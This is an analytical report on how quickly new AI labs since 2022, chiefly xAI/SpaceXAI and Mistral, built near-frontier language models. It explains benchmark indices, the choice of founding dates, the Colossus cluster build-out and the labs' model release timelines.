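# How long new AI labs have taken to build near-frontier models since 2022

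## How founding dates and near-frontier status are defined

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, dozens of companies have set out to train general-purpose AI models as good as those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some are startups created for the purpose, and others are older companies that reorganised to do it. Radical Ventures, an investor in several of the startups, counts more than 40 researcher-led labs that have raised about $40 billion between them. A few newcomers have come close to the leaders. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, placed Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI (the former xAI), Z AI (also known as Zhipu) and Meta within ten points of first place on its index. One or two labs at a time had held the lead on that index for most of the period since late 2022.

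The time a lab took is the gap between its founding and its first near-frontier model, and both dates are debatable. A company can have four or five plausible founding dates, and "near-frontier" means little until someone chooses a test and how far behind the leaders a model can score.

### How labs make and score a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Labs build one in two stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and has it predict each next token. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it mostly continues text and follows requests poorly. In post-training, the lab tunes the model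 on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program reinforces whatever earned a high score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the progress since then has come from post-training.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A run of 10^25 FLOP, a size often mentioned in debates about regulation, is ten trillion trillion operations and takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists computation as one of three main ingredients of better models, along with training data and improved algorithms.

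To compare the results, testers run models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Any single benchmark wears out. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the useful life of most at one to three years, after which the top models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Epoch's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The stitching works because many models have taken several of the same tests, so their results reveal which tests are harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

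expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have different slopes. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

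Epoch calculates the ECI only from benchmark results. Its current method and the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), both leave out release dates and training compute, so a model doesn't score higher simply because it is newer or used more compute. This makes the ECI suitable for measuring how long new labs take to get near the frontier.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure, a weighted average. The November 2026 version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tasks are mostly in English and lean towards long practical jobs, such as business projects that span several weeks of material. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, which changes the scores abruptly. The top score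 dropped from 73 to 50 with the move to version 4.0 in January 2026, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* noted, though no model had got worse. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared, but a lab's rank on the day of release is still usable.

The third common yardstick, LMArena (now Arena), measures which answers people prefer. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess, so the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other. These comparisons stay largely stable even as voters become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and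 August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

The top of the Arena table is less reliable. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing two votes was enough to replace the first-placed model with another version of GPT-4. Companies can also test many unreleased variants on the site and publish only the best one. Singh and colleagues documented this practice, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises. A new lab that wants to make an impression has a strong incentive to do this. Arena ratings are therefore a useful cross-check on the other two indices but a poor threshold for near-frontier status.

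### Three milestones

The same milestones apply to every lab:

- First model trained from scratch. The lab runs its own pretraining, starting from random parameters. A company that downloads another developer's published model and tunes it has not reached this point, however good the result.
- First near-frontier model. The model is no more than six months behind the leaders' trend on the ECI at its release. This is the main finishing line.
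- First leading-group model. The model enters the top five of the Artificial Analysis index at its release.

A model counts as near-frontier if its ECI is at least as high as the leaders' trend line was six months before the model's launch. Epoch AI fits that line through the models that set a new high score when they came out. The line stood at 144 in early March 2025 and 151 in early September, so a model launched that September needed an ECI of about 144.

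The margin in points has grown because the frontier has advanced faster. Epoch finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year since, with a jump of almost five points between the two trends in September 2024. Six months of progress equaled about 3 points in early 2024 and about 7 points in 2026.

This makes early judgments much less certain than recent ones. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, has a 90% ECI interval that spans 3.3 points, or less than three months of progress at the current pace. The interval for Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, spans 6.6 points, or more than a year of progress at the old pace. A lab that seems to have missed the line by a month or two in 2024 may well have crossed it. This report uses launch dates, because a few of Epoch's release dates are later (it lists Grok 3 under April 2025, though xAI launched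 it in February).

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, set a precedent for the leading-group line by using a top-five place on the same index to define a new lab's first frontier model. However, it accepted a place at any time and also allowed for strong unreleased models. A top-five place is hard to reach because the index ranks individual models, so one company can fill several places. When FutureSearch wrote its question in early August 2026, variants from Anthropic and OpenAI held all five. Three weeks earlier, the best model from any other lab was Moonshot's Kimi K3, three points behind the leader. The index began in January 2024, so no lab could have passed this test in 2023.

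Earlier discussions tended to use a fixed standard, most often "a GPT-4-class model". That standard was demanding for about a year. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI, and in February 2024 Claude 3 Opus topped Epoch's table with 126.5. By July 2024 GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold as its small, cheap model, scored 126.9. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b as a free download. It scores 136.8, some ten points above GPT-4, but was still 13 points below the leaders' line, almost twice the gap that the near-frontier test allows. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, so a lab that first matched GPT-4 that year would have shown that it could train a model, but little about whether it could compete.

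A compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP becomes outdated in a similar way. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same number of operations costs less each year and produces a better model. The threshold also measures how much compute a lab used, not how good its model is, so it can include a mediocre model and exclude a strong one that was trained efficiently. Companies have also mostly stopped publishing the figure. Epoch AI has far less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, so for many labs nobody outside could say when they crossed the threshold. Compute estimates, with wide error bars, matter a great deal for explaining which labs got near the frontier first, but compute is a poor way to define near-frontier status.

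### When the clock starts

A lab's start date can be defined in at least five ways: the month the founders began work, the month they incorporated, the date of the public announcement, the day the first large computing cluster came online, or, for an older company, the date it changed direction to compete in building frontier models.

Take an invented lab, Larch AI. It launches a model with an ECI of 145 in September 2025, just enough to count as near-frontier.

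| Event in Larch's history | Month | Months to near-frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Founders start work | January 2024 | 20 |
| Incorporation | March 2024 | 18 |
| Public announcement | July 2024 | 14 |
| First large cluster running | January 2025 | 8 |

The lab is the same in every row, but its time falls from 20 months at the top of the table to 8 at the bottom. Larch would probably prefer to publicize the 8-month figure. If Larch had sold translation software since March 2018 and turned to frontier models only in March 2024, counting from its founding would give seven and a half years.

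A lab's founding date can differ by months depending on the source or the event chosen. The Nevada business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), gives 9 March 2023 as the formation date of X.AI Corp., while Fortune (2023) covered the public launch on 12 July, four months later. Mistral AI dates its founding to April 2023, its first employee to 5 June and its first model to 27 September. The model therefore took about five months from the founding or less than four from the first hire, a large difference for such a short project. An EA Forum wiki entry wrongly gives May 2021 as Anthropic's founding date. The company says it was founded at the beginning of that year, and it announced its first funding round on 28 May (Anthropic, 2021).

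Each lab's start date is the month it was founded as an organisation. Where the public announcement came later, both dates appear. This report uses the founding date because company registers and the labs' own histories usually record it, whereas the founders' first work tends to leave no public trace. An announcement is a publicity decision, and a lab can delay it for as long as it likes. Counting from the cluster date would leave out the time spent getting chips, which is part of a new lab's job. Arthur Mensch told Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that Mistral started with no GPUs and trained its first model on about 500.

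Counting from the founding date still makes some labs look faster than they were, because it leaves out earlier preparation. A team may have worked together for years at a previous employer, or a parent company may have bought the chips before the lab formally existed. Choosing a different founding month doesn't remove that advantage, so it has to be considered later as one of the explanations for speed.

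For an established company, the count starts at the restart date, the month in which it reorganised or changed direction to train frontier language models. Choosing this date takes more judgement than finding a registration date, because companies reorganise often and the reorganisation that seems decisive in hindsight is usually the one that came before a good model. Times for restarted companies are therefore less certain than times for startups. They also measure something slightly different, since these companies already had staff, revenue and often data centres.

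### Which labs are in the sample

The comparison includes labs that started in 2023 or later, or restarted after ChatGPT appeared, and that set out to build their own general-purpose models to rival the leaders', whether or not they succeeded.

This report counts eight labs as newly founded. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral both date from spring 2023. DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI are Chinese. The other three, Reflection, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, are American labs led by well-known researchers and executives. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It fits the rule most loosely of the eight, since it named a safe superintelligence as its only product and published no roadmap for building one.

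This report counts Zhipu (which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing), the phone maker Xiaomi, Meta and Microsoft as restarts. MiniMax in Shanghai and Inflection in California both started shortly before ChatGPT's release, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude them. The report includes them, with their dates flagged, because they faced much the same competition as labs a year younger and are informative cases.

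Excluding labs that have not yet reached near-frontier status makes the process look faster than it is. Suppose three labs reach it after 18, 24 and 30 months, and three others are still trying after 36. The average for the first three is 24 months, but half of the six labs have already spent 36 months without reaching it. The data should include such labs as censored cases, with the time each has spent so far recorded as a minimum.

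The fourteen labs are still not a random sample. The rule excludes most of the startups that Radical Ventures counts, because they are pursuing something other than a conventional language model, such as "world models" that predict how a physical scene will change. Among the labs that qualify, the famous and well-funded ones are the best documented, so a small lab that tried in 2023 and folded quietly could easily be missing. The included labs' greater funding and the missing failures probably both make entry look faster than it is for a typical newcomer.

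### How long OpenAI and Anthropic took

OpenAI and one other startup founded before the 2023 entrants went on to lead the field, so they are the natural comparison. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. GPT-4, which Epoch treats as the first real frontier model in its standard dataset, came out seven years and three months later, on 14 March 2023. That figure overstates how long the work takes, because OpenAI had no leader to follow and spent its first years on a broad range of research before committing to scaling up language models. It had also already produced GPT-3 in 2020.

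Anthropic's case is closer to that of the newer labs. Its founders, several of whom had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI and started the company at the beginning of 2021. Its first near-frontier model on the ECI is Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch dates to 29 February 2024, about 38 months after the founding and 33 months after the May 2021 announcement. Claude 3 Opus passed the six-month test by only half a point, even though it had the highest score in the table. The margin was narrow because GPT-4 had scored well above Epoch's fitted line, and the line kept rising over the next year while the top score barely changed.

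Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, about 15 months after the company was founded. It held the model back for safety research and released Claude only when the gap between it and the public state of the art had shrunk. If this account is accurate, the first version was ahead of any model the public could use at the time. Anthropic's account is the only evidence, since that version has no ECI score, but the claim is plausible for a team that had already built GPT-3. Anthropic's baseline is therefore between 15 and 38 months, depending on whether an unreleased model counts.

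Both companies began with budgets that now look small. Radical Ventures estimates that they raised a combined $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's release, and that the newer labs raised roughly seven times as much in a single year.

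## xAI and Mistral, both founded in spring 2023

xAI and Mistral started within about a month of each other, and by the end of 2023 each had trained and released a language model of its own. xAI went on to raise billions of dollars and build one of the largest computing clusters in the world. Mistral started with a few hundred chips and gave away small models that ran on a single graphics card. In early 2024 Mistral looked closer to the leaders. A year later xAI had overtaken it, and in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

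| Months since founding | xAI (March 2023) | Mistral (April 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
| 8 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 |
| 10 | | Mistral Large, February 2024 |
| 15 | | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 |
| 17 | Grok-2, August 2024 | |
| 23 | Grok-3, February 2025 | |
| 25 | | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 |
| 28 | Grok 4, July 2025 | |
| 32 | | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 |
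| 36 | | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 |
| 37 | Grok 4.3, April 2026 | |
| 40 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | |
| 41 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | |
| 42 | Grok 4.7, September 2026 | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 |

xAI's months run from its registration in Nevada. Counted from the public launch in July 2023, each figure is four months shorter. Mistral announced itself in June 2023 with a seed round of €105 million, two months after its founding.

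### The founding teams

Neither company had to learn from scratch how to train a language model. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later left, hired engineers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Unveils Grok, Here's Everything You Need To Know* (2023). His eleven xAI co-founders included Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jimmy Ba, who co-invented Adam, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

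Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris. Mensch came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta, and their earlier research explains a lot about Mistral's first models. Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla, which examined how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a bigger model and more text. The team found that labs had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same compute.

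Lample and Lacroix worked on Meta's LLaMA, which came out in February 2023. Its developers trained small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommended. Reaching a given score this way takes more training compute, but the finished model is cheaper to run, which may justify the extra training cost if it will be run billions of times. Two months after LLaMA's release, Lample and Lacroix were running Mistral, a company built on that idea.

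### Mistral 7B, Grok-1 and Mixtral

Mistral released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023 under a licence that let anyone use it for any purpose. The model has 7.3 billion parameters. In Mistral's own tests, it beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model almost twice its size, on every benchmark. Its parameters take up about 15 gigabytes at normal precision, so it fitted on a good gaming graphics card. A great many developers ran it at home and tuned it for their own purposes.

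xAI announced Grok-1 five weeks later. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company said it had trained a 33-billion-parameter prototype, Grok-0, after its July launch, and had then spent two months improving it into Grok-1. The whole effort took four months. Grok-1 was a much bigger model than Mistral's. Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* gives its size as 314 billion parameters, in a mixture-of-experts design. In such a model, part of the network consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Grok-1 has eight experts and uses two at a time, so only about 79 billion parameters work on any one token.

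Mistral used the same design for Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, with 46.7 billion parameters in all and 12.9 billion active. The companies' own results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects, show where each model stood:

| Model | Release | Active parameters | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | 86.4% |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | 60.1% |
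| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 79 billion | 73.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 12.9 billion | 70.6% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | undisclosed | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | 84.0% |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | undisclosed | 87.5% |

Mixtral came within three points of Grok-1 with a sixth as many active parameters. It also roughly equalled GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which scored 70.0%. Arena voters also rated the two about equally. In late December 2023, Mixtral had a rating of 1121, against 1117 for the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and was the highest-rated open-weight model there. This was a remarkable result for an eight-month-old company of a few dozen people.

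Mistral's model was still a long way from GPT-4. The near-frontier test takes no account of a model's size, price or licence. On the leaders' trend at the time, a model released in late 2023 needed an ECI of about 124, only two points below GPT-4's score, so it had to nearly match GPT-4. Mistral had matched OpenAI's previous generation at a fraction of the running cost. That efficiency was worth a lot to customers, but a lab can keep improving efficiency for years while staying a generation behind.

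Grok-1 also fell short. It beat GPT-3.5 on all four benchmarks in xAI's announcement but lost to GPT-4 on all four, by the most in mathematics, where it scored 62.9% on school word problems against GPT-4's 92.0%. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear whether anyone independent had verified the results. xAI itself acknowledged that its training data might have contained the benchmark questions, which are on the web. Its staff therefore also graded the models by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam published after they had collected the data. Grok-1 scored 59%, Anthropic's Claude 2 55% and GPT-4 68%. The order hardly changed, which suggests that leaked questions weren't the reason for Grok-1's lead over GPT-3.5.

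### The first serious challenges to GPT-4

On 26 February 2024, ten months after its founding, Mistral released Mistral Large. This time it kept the weights private and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. Mistral called it the second-best model generally available to developers, after GPT-4. If that was right, Mistral had progressed very quickly, but the ranking also depended on unusually weak competition, since Google's strongest model wasn't yet on sale to developers and Anthropic was about to release Claude 3. Claude 3 Opus only just passed the near-frontier test a few days later, which suggests the threshold was then about 126, almost exactly GPT-4's score. Since Mistral itself ranked Mistral Large behind GPT-4, the model very probably fell short of the threshold.

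Mistral Large 2 is the best candidate for a near-frontier Mistral model. It came out on 24 July 2024, 15 months after the founding, with 123 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Mistral described it as on a par with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's largest Llama. By then the near-frontier line had risen to an ECI of a little over 128, and Large 2's ECI is too uncertain to tell whether it crossed. It seems safe to say only that Mistral was close enough to the leaders in the summer of 2024 that it may have done so.

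Grok-2 followed three weeks later, 17 months after xAI's registration and 13 after its launch. xAI had tested an early version on Arena under a false name, and in late August the released model tied for second place there, above the May version of GPT-4o. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reported that xAI had trained it on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* (2024), though otherwise bullish about Musk, called the Grok chatbot "still mediocre" beside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both judgements can be right, since Arena voters compare single answers and a reviewer judges a whole product.

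So in August 2024 the two companies were roughly level, and both were at or just under the line.

### How xAI built Colossus

While finishing Grok-2, xAI was building Colossus, a far larger cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk and his engineers described how they built it when they launched Grok-3 in February 2025, and reporters had covered several of the steps as they happened.

A new data centre takes one and a half to two years to build, so xAI began by looking for an empty factory and took over a former Electrolux appliance plant in Memphis. Hetzner reported that xAI chose Memphis only in June 2024. The plant had the floor space and some industrial power, but its supply of about 15 megawatts was a small part of what the chips would need.

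xAI then needed chips. It had raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Musk was already a valued Nvidia customer through Tesla. According to Hetzner, xAI also got a head start by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla. A new lab without such a connection would have had to wait its turn.

Power was the hardest part. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, networking and cooling. The city's utility expected the finished site to draw as much as 150 megawatts, and the grid connection for that was months away, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Semafor counted 20 of them, enough to supply 50,000 homes, and reported that xAI had not applied for permits. Residents and environmental lawyers objected to the air pollution. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, long after the cluster had finished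 the work the turbines were brought in to power.

The last steps were to cool the chips and get them to work together. xAI installed liquid cooling and rented mobile chillers. When thousands of chips start and stop a calculation at the same moment, their power draw swings sharply, so the company added Tesla batteries to smooth it. Engineers then had to wire every server into one network and find the faults. Nvidia later said that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

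Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the cluster had come online over the weekend, with 100,000 H100s, 122 days "from start to finish". That puts the start at the beginning of May, about a month before the reported choice of Memphis. Either xAI had started work or signed contracts before the choice became public, or Musk was counting between other events. Four months, or even five, is extremely quick for a data centre of this size.

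It is harder to establish how much of the cluster was running. Musk had already said on 22 July that training had begun on 100,000 chips. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, replied that the site was drawing about 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for perhaps 4,000 chips, though his figure left out the mobile generators. In September, after Musk's second announcement, Semafor wrote that the site probably still lacked the power to run all 100,000 at once. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, did not approve the full grid connection until November.

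| What xAI or Musk said | When | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has begun on 100,000 chips | July 2024 | Grid supply far too small; generators made up an unknown part |
| 100,000 chips are online after 122 days | September 2024 | Building and chips in place; reporters doubted there was power for all of them |
| The cluster will double to 200,000 chips "in a few months" | September 2024 | Nvidia confirmed in October that the expansion was under way |
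| The doubling took 92 days | February 2025 | None on the date when all 200,000 were working |

Some of the 200,000 chips were H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s but have more memory, so the expansion roughly doubled the computing power. xAI probably installed chips about as fast as it claimed but powered them more slowly. A lab's progress depends on when its chips have power, and nobody outside xAI knows that date.

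### Grok-3 and Grok 4

xAI launched Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, less than six months after Musk announced that Colossus was online. It was 23 months old, or 19 from the public launch. Musk had said the previous summer that Grok-3 would be out by December and should be the most powerful AI in the world. It was two months late, and the second half of the prediction nearly came true. An early version went to first place on Arena, with the first rating above 1400 in the site's history. xAI also showed a reasoning version, five months after OpenAI's first.

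Most outside testing of Grok-3 had to wait until xAI offered it to developers in April. At launch, there was little evidence beyond an Arena rating and xAI's own benchmark scores. Even so, Grok-3 very probably passed the near-frontier test. The ECI line for a model launched that February was around 132, just two points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because six months earlier the leaders hadn't yet made the jump that came with reasoning models. Labs that launched strong models that winter therefore had an easier target than those that launched in the spring. Grok-3 is the safe choice for xAI's first near-frontier model, 23 months after the company was founded, though Grok-2 may have qualified at 17 months.

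The evidence for Grok 4 is much stronger. Artificial Analysis tested it before its release on 9 July 2025 and gave it 73 points on its index, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was xAI's first time in the lead. The company had joined the leading group by its 28th month at the latest, three days before the second anniversary of its public launch.

### Why Mistral's gap widened

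Mistral kept improving its models after Large 2. In May 2025 it released Medium 3, which it said performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It charged $2 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o and $15 for Claude. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows new models closely, found it more interesting that customers could run the model on their own machines, even though its weights weren't open. Low prices and self-hosting were already Mistral's strengths, but GPT-4o was by then a year old, and OpenAI and Google had moved on to reasoning models. Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI's.

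A delay like that would have done less harm a year earlier. To stay at the frontier after reaching it, a lab has to improve as fast as the leaders do, and when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the leaders jumped ahead and then more than doubled their pace. A hypothetical lab that was four months behind in August 2024 and kept improving by 6 ECI points a year, which had been enough to keep up until then, would be about 11 months behind by August 2025. From outside it would seem to have stumbled, even though it was improving as fast as before.

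Something like this probably happened to Mistral, though it may also have slowed down. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, was a much bigger mixture-of-experts model, with 675 billion parameters and 41 billion active. Mistral priced its output at $1.50 per million tokens, less than it had charged for Medium 3. The next flagship, Medium 3.5, came out on 29 April 2026 and was smaller. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code*, it replaced separate models for chat, reasoning and programming with a single model of 128 billion parameters, all active for every token. Each answer therefore takes a lot of computation, but the model is simple to run and needs only four chips.

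Medium 3.5 scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral's highest result up to then, according to the model catalogue labindex.pages.dev. The catalogue doesn't give the version of the index. If it was the one introduced in January 2026, on which the best model scored 50 at launch, Mistral was at least 11 points behind. Its score was well above the median of 15 for open-weight models. In the three years since its founding, Mistral had gone from competing with Anthropic for second place to leading among open-weight models.

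### xAI's slip and its return inside SpaceX

xAI had trouble staying at the frontier too. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month. An updated model, Grok 4.1, reached first place on Arena on 17 November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced it the next day. By the following spring xAI was clearly behind. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described both it and Meta as "long stuck in AI's second tier". By then about half of xAI's twelve founders had left.

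In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, which later went public and agreed to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular AI programming tool, for $60 billion. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Its Grok 4.3, released on 30 April, improved substantially on some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a gain of 321 rating points over the previous version on a test of professional office work, but the model was far from the top of the overall index.

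Grok 4.5 closed most of the gap on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that it was the company's first release since the stock-market listing and the Cursor purchase. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it 16 points above Grok 4.3 and behind only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported Musk as saying that SpaceXAI had pretrained a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model then in use on X, and had added data from Cursor.

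Grok 4.5 held its place in the top five for less than a month. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and by early August, when FutureSearch looked at the table, variants of Anthropic and OpenAI models held all five positions. On 12 August SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, which scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked only Claude Opus 5, at 63, and Fable 5, at 62, above it. Grok 4.6 also cost much less to use, and on long office tasks it averaged about 53 steps, compared with 103 for Opus 5. SpaceXAI did not pretrain a new base model for it. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes a longer round of additional training and new worked examples, many of which Grok 4.5 had generated. The five-point gain over Grok 4.5 took five weeks and came from post-training and extra data alone, which shows how much a lab can now gain without a new pretraining run.

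Investors were more cautious. John Belton, a portfolio manager, told Axios that he wouldn't say Musk's company or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, both of which had stronger unreleased models. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models".

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one software engineering test, 71.0% to 70.0%, but lost on long command-line tasks, 38.0% to 57.9%. The main table compares Grok 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis had placed level with Fable 5.1 at the top of its index twelve days earlier, appears only in a few charts, where Grok does well. By SpaceXAI's own numbers, Musk's prediction was wrong, but Grok 4.7 was a strong model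 that cost a fifth as much per token as Fable 5.1.

It was still SpaceXAI's latest flagship in early December. In June Musk had promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. The company released models in July, August and September, but only two of them had new base models, and it released none in October or November. Musk blamed the delay to Grok 4.8 partly on a rewrite of the company's training software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). As of 6 December, Grok 4.8 had no official release date or published benchmark results (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026). When asked whether it would beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said it wasn't as good.

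A year ago, Musk said Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, and xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. It is still in training, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an account of the delays by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Musk has tended to predict releases months too early and rank his models a place or two too high, so dating xAI's progress by his announcements would have made nearly every entry in the timeline wrong.

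### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of its newest flagship, Large 4, on 6 October 2026, almost exactly three and a half years after the company was founded. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Mistral started with no chips of its own, and the cluster it now owns is small for late 2026. Two years earlier, xAI had installed around 25 times as many chips, though of an older type.

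Mistral released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Three more weeks of reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on the command-line test from 28% to 41%, slightly above the 38% that SpaceXAI reports for Grok 4.7. Companies often run such tests with different settings, so it is uncertain which of the two models is better, but they are evidently close on this kind of work. On the software engineering test, the preview scored 61.7%, about nine points below Grok 4.7.

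Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, a narrower claim than the one it made for Mistral Large in 2024. Large 4 tied with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents and used 47% fewer tokens. In blind comparisons, professional programmers preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of tasks. They preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%, a figure Mistral itself published.

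Mistral's record in computer security is more mixed than its publicity suggests. It advertises Large 4 as a leader among open models in defensive security, but its own chart shows models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi scoring five or six points higher. Mistral also has the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws, but several of the strongest closed models score near zero because they refuse to attempt it. Mistral's high rank on that test therefore reflects other companies' safety rules as much as its own progress.

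### Several explanations fit the same dates

xAI released its first model about five weeks after Mistral did. The two companies were close together in August 2024, and xAI was well ahead by the following summer. The obvious explanation, which may well be right, is that xAI built a huge cluster, Colossus, and Mistral didn't, and the gap opened within months. But xAI also had far more money, more interest in expensive closed models, a different team, and a social network with plenty of data and users. The release dates alone don't show which of these differences mattered.

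Comparing each company with its own past tells us a little more. Grok-2 tied for second place on Arena before Colossus existed, so xAI didn't need 100,000 chips to get close to the leaders, though it may have needed them to move ahead. xAI then fell back in early 2026 despite having far more computing power than it had used for Grok 4. Having chips also doesn't guarantee using them well. SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the original Colossus site to its newer data centres. It rented the site to Anthropic, one of its main rivals, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

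The recovery with Grok 4.5 is no easier to explain, because it followed three changes within about five months: a merger, a base model three times the size, and the addition of Cursor's data. Musk credited the data and the training, though an investor might credit the merger that paid for them.

Mistral's aims are also unclear. It may have fallen behind because it couldn't afford the computing power that reasoning models and larger base models required. Or it may have decided that European banks and governments would pay for a model they could run on their own machines, even if it was a year behind, and spent its money accordingly. Either explanation would account for its small models, low prices and open weights.

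## DeepSeek and what it inherited from its parent fund

On 20 January 2025, a month before xAI launched Grok-3, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. DeepSeek was 18 months old, with no outside investors and no computing cluster close to the size of Colossus. But its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had been buying AI chips since before ChatGPT existed, so the company's age may understate how long the work took.

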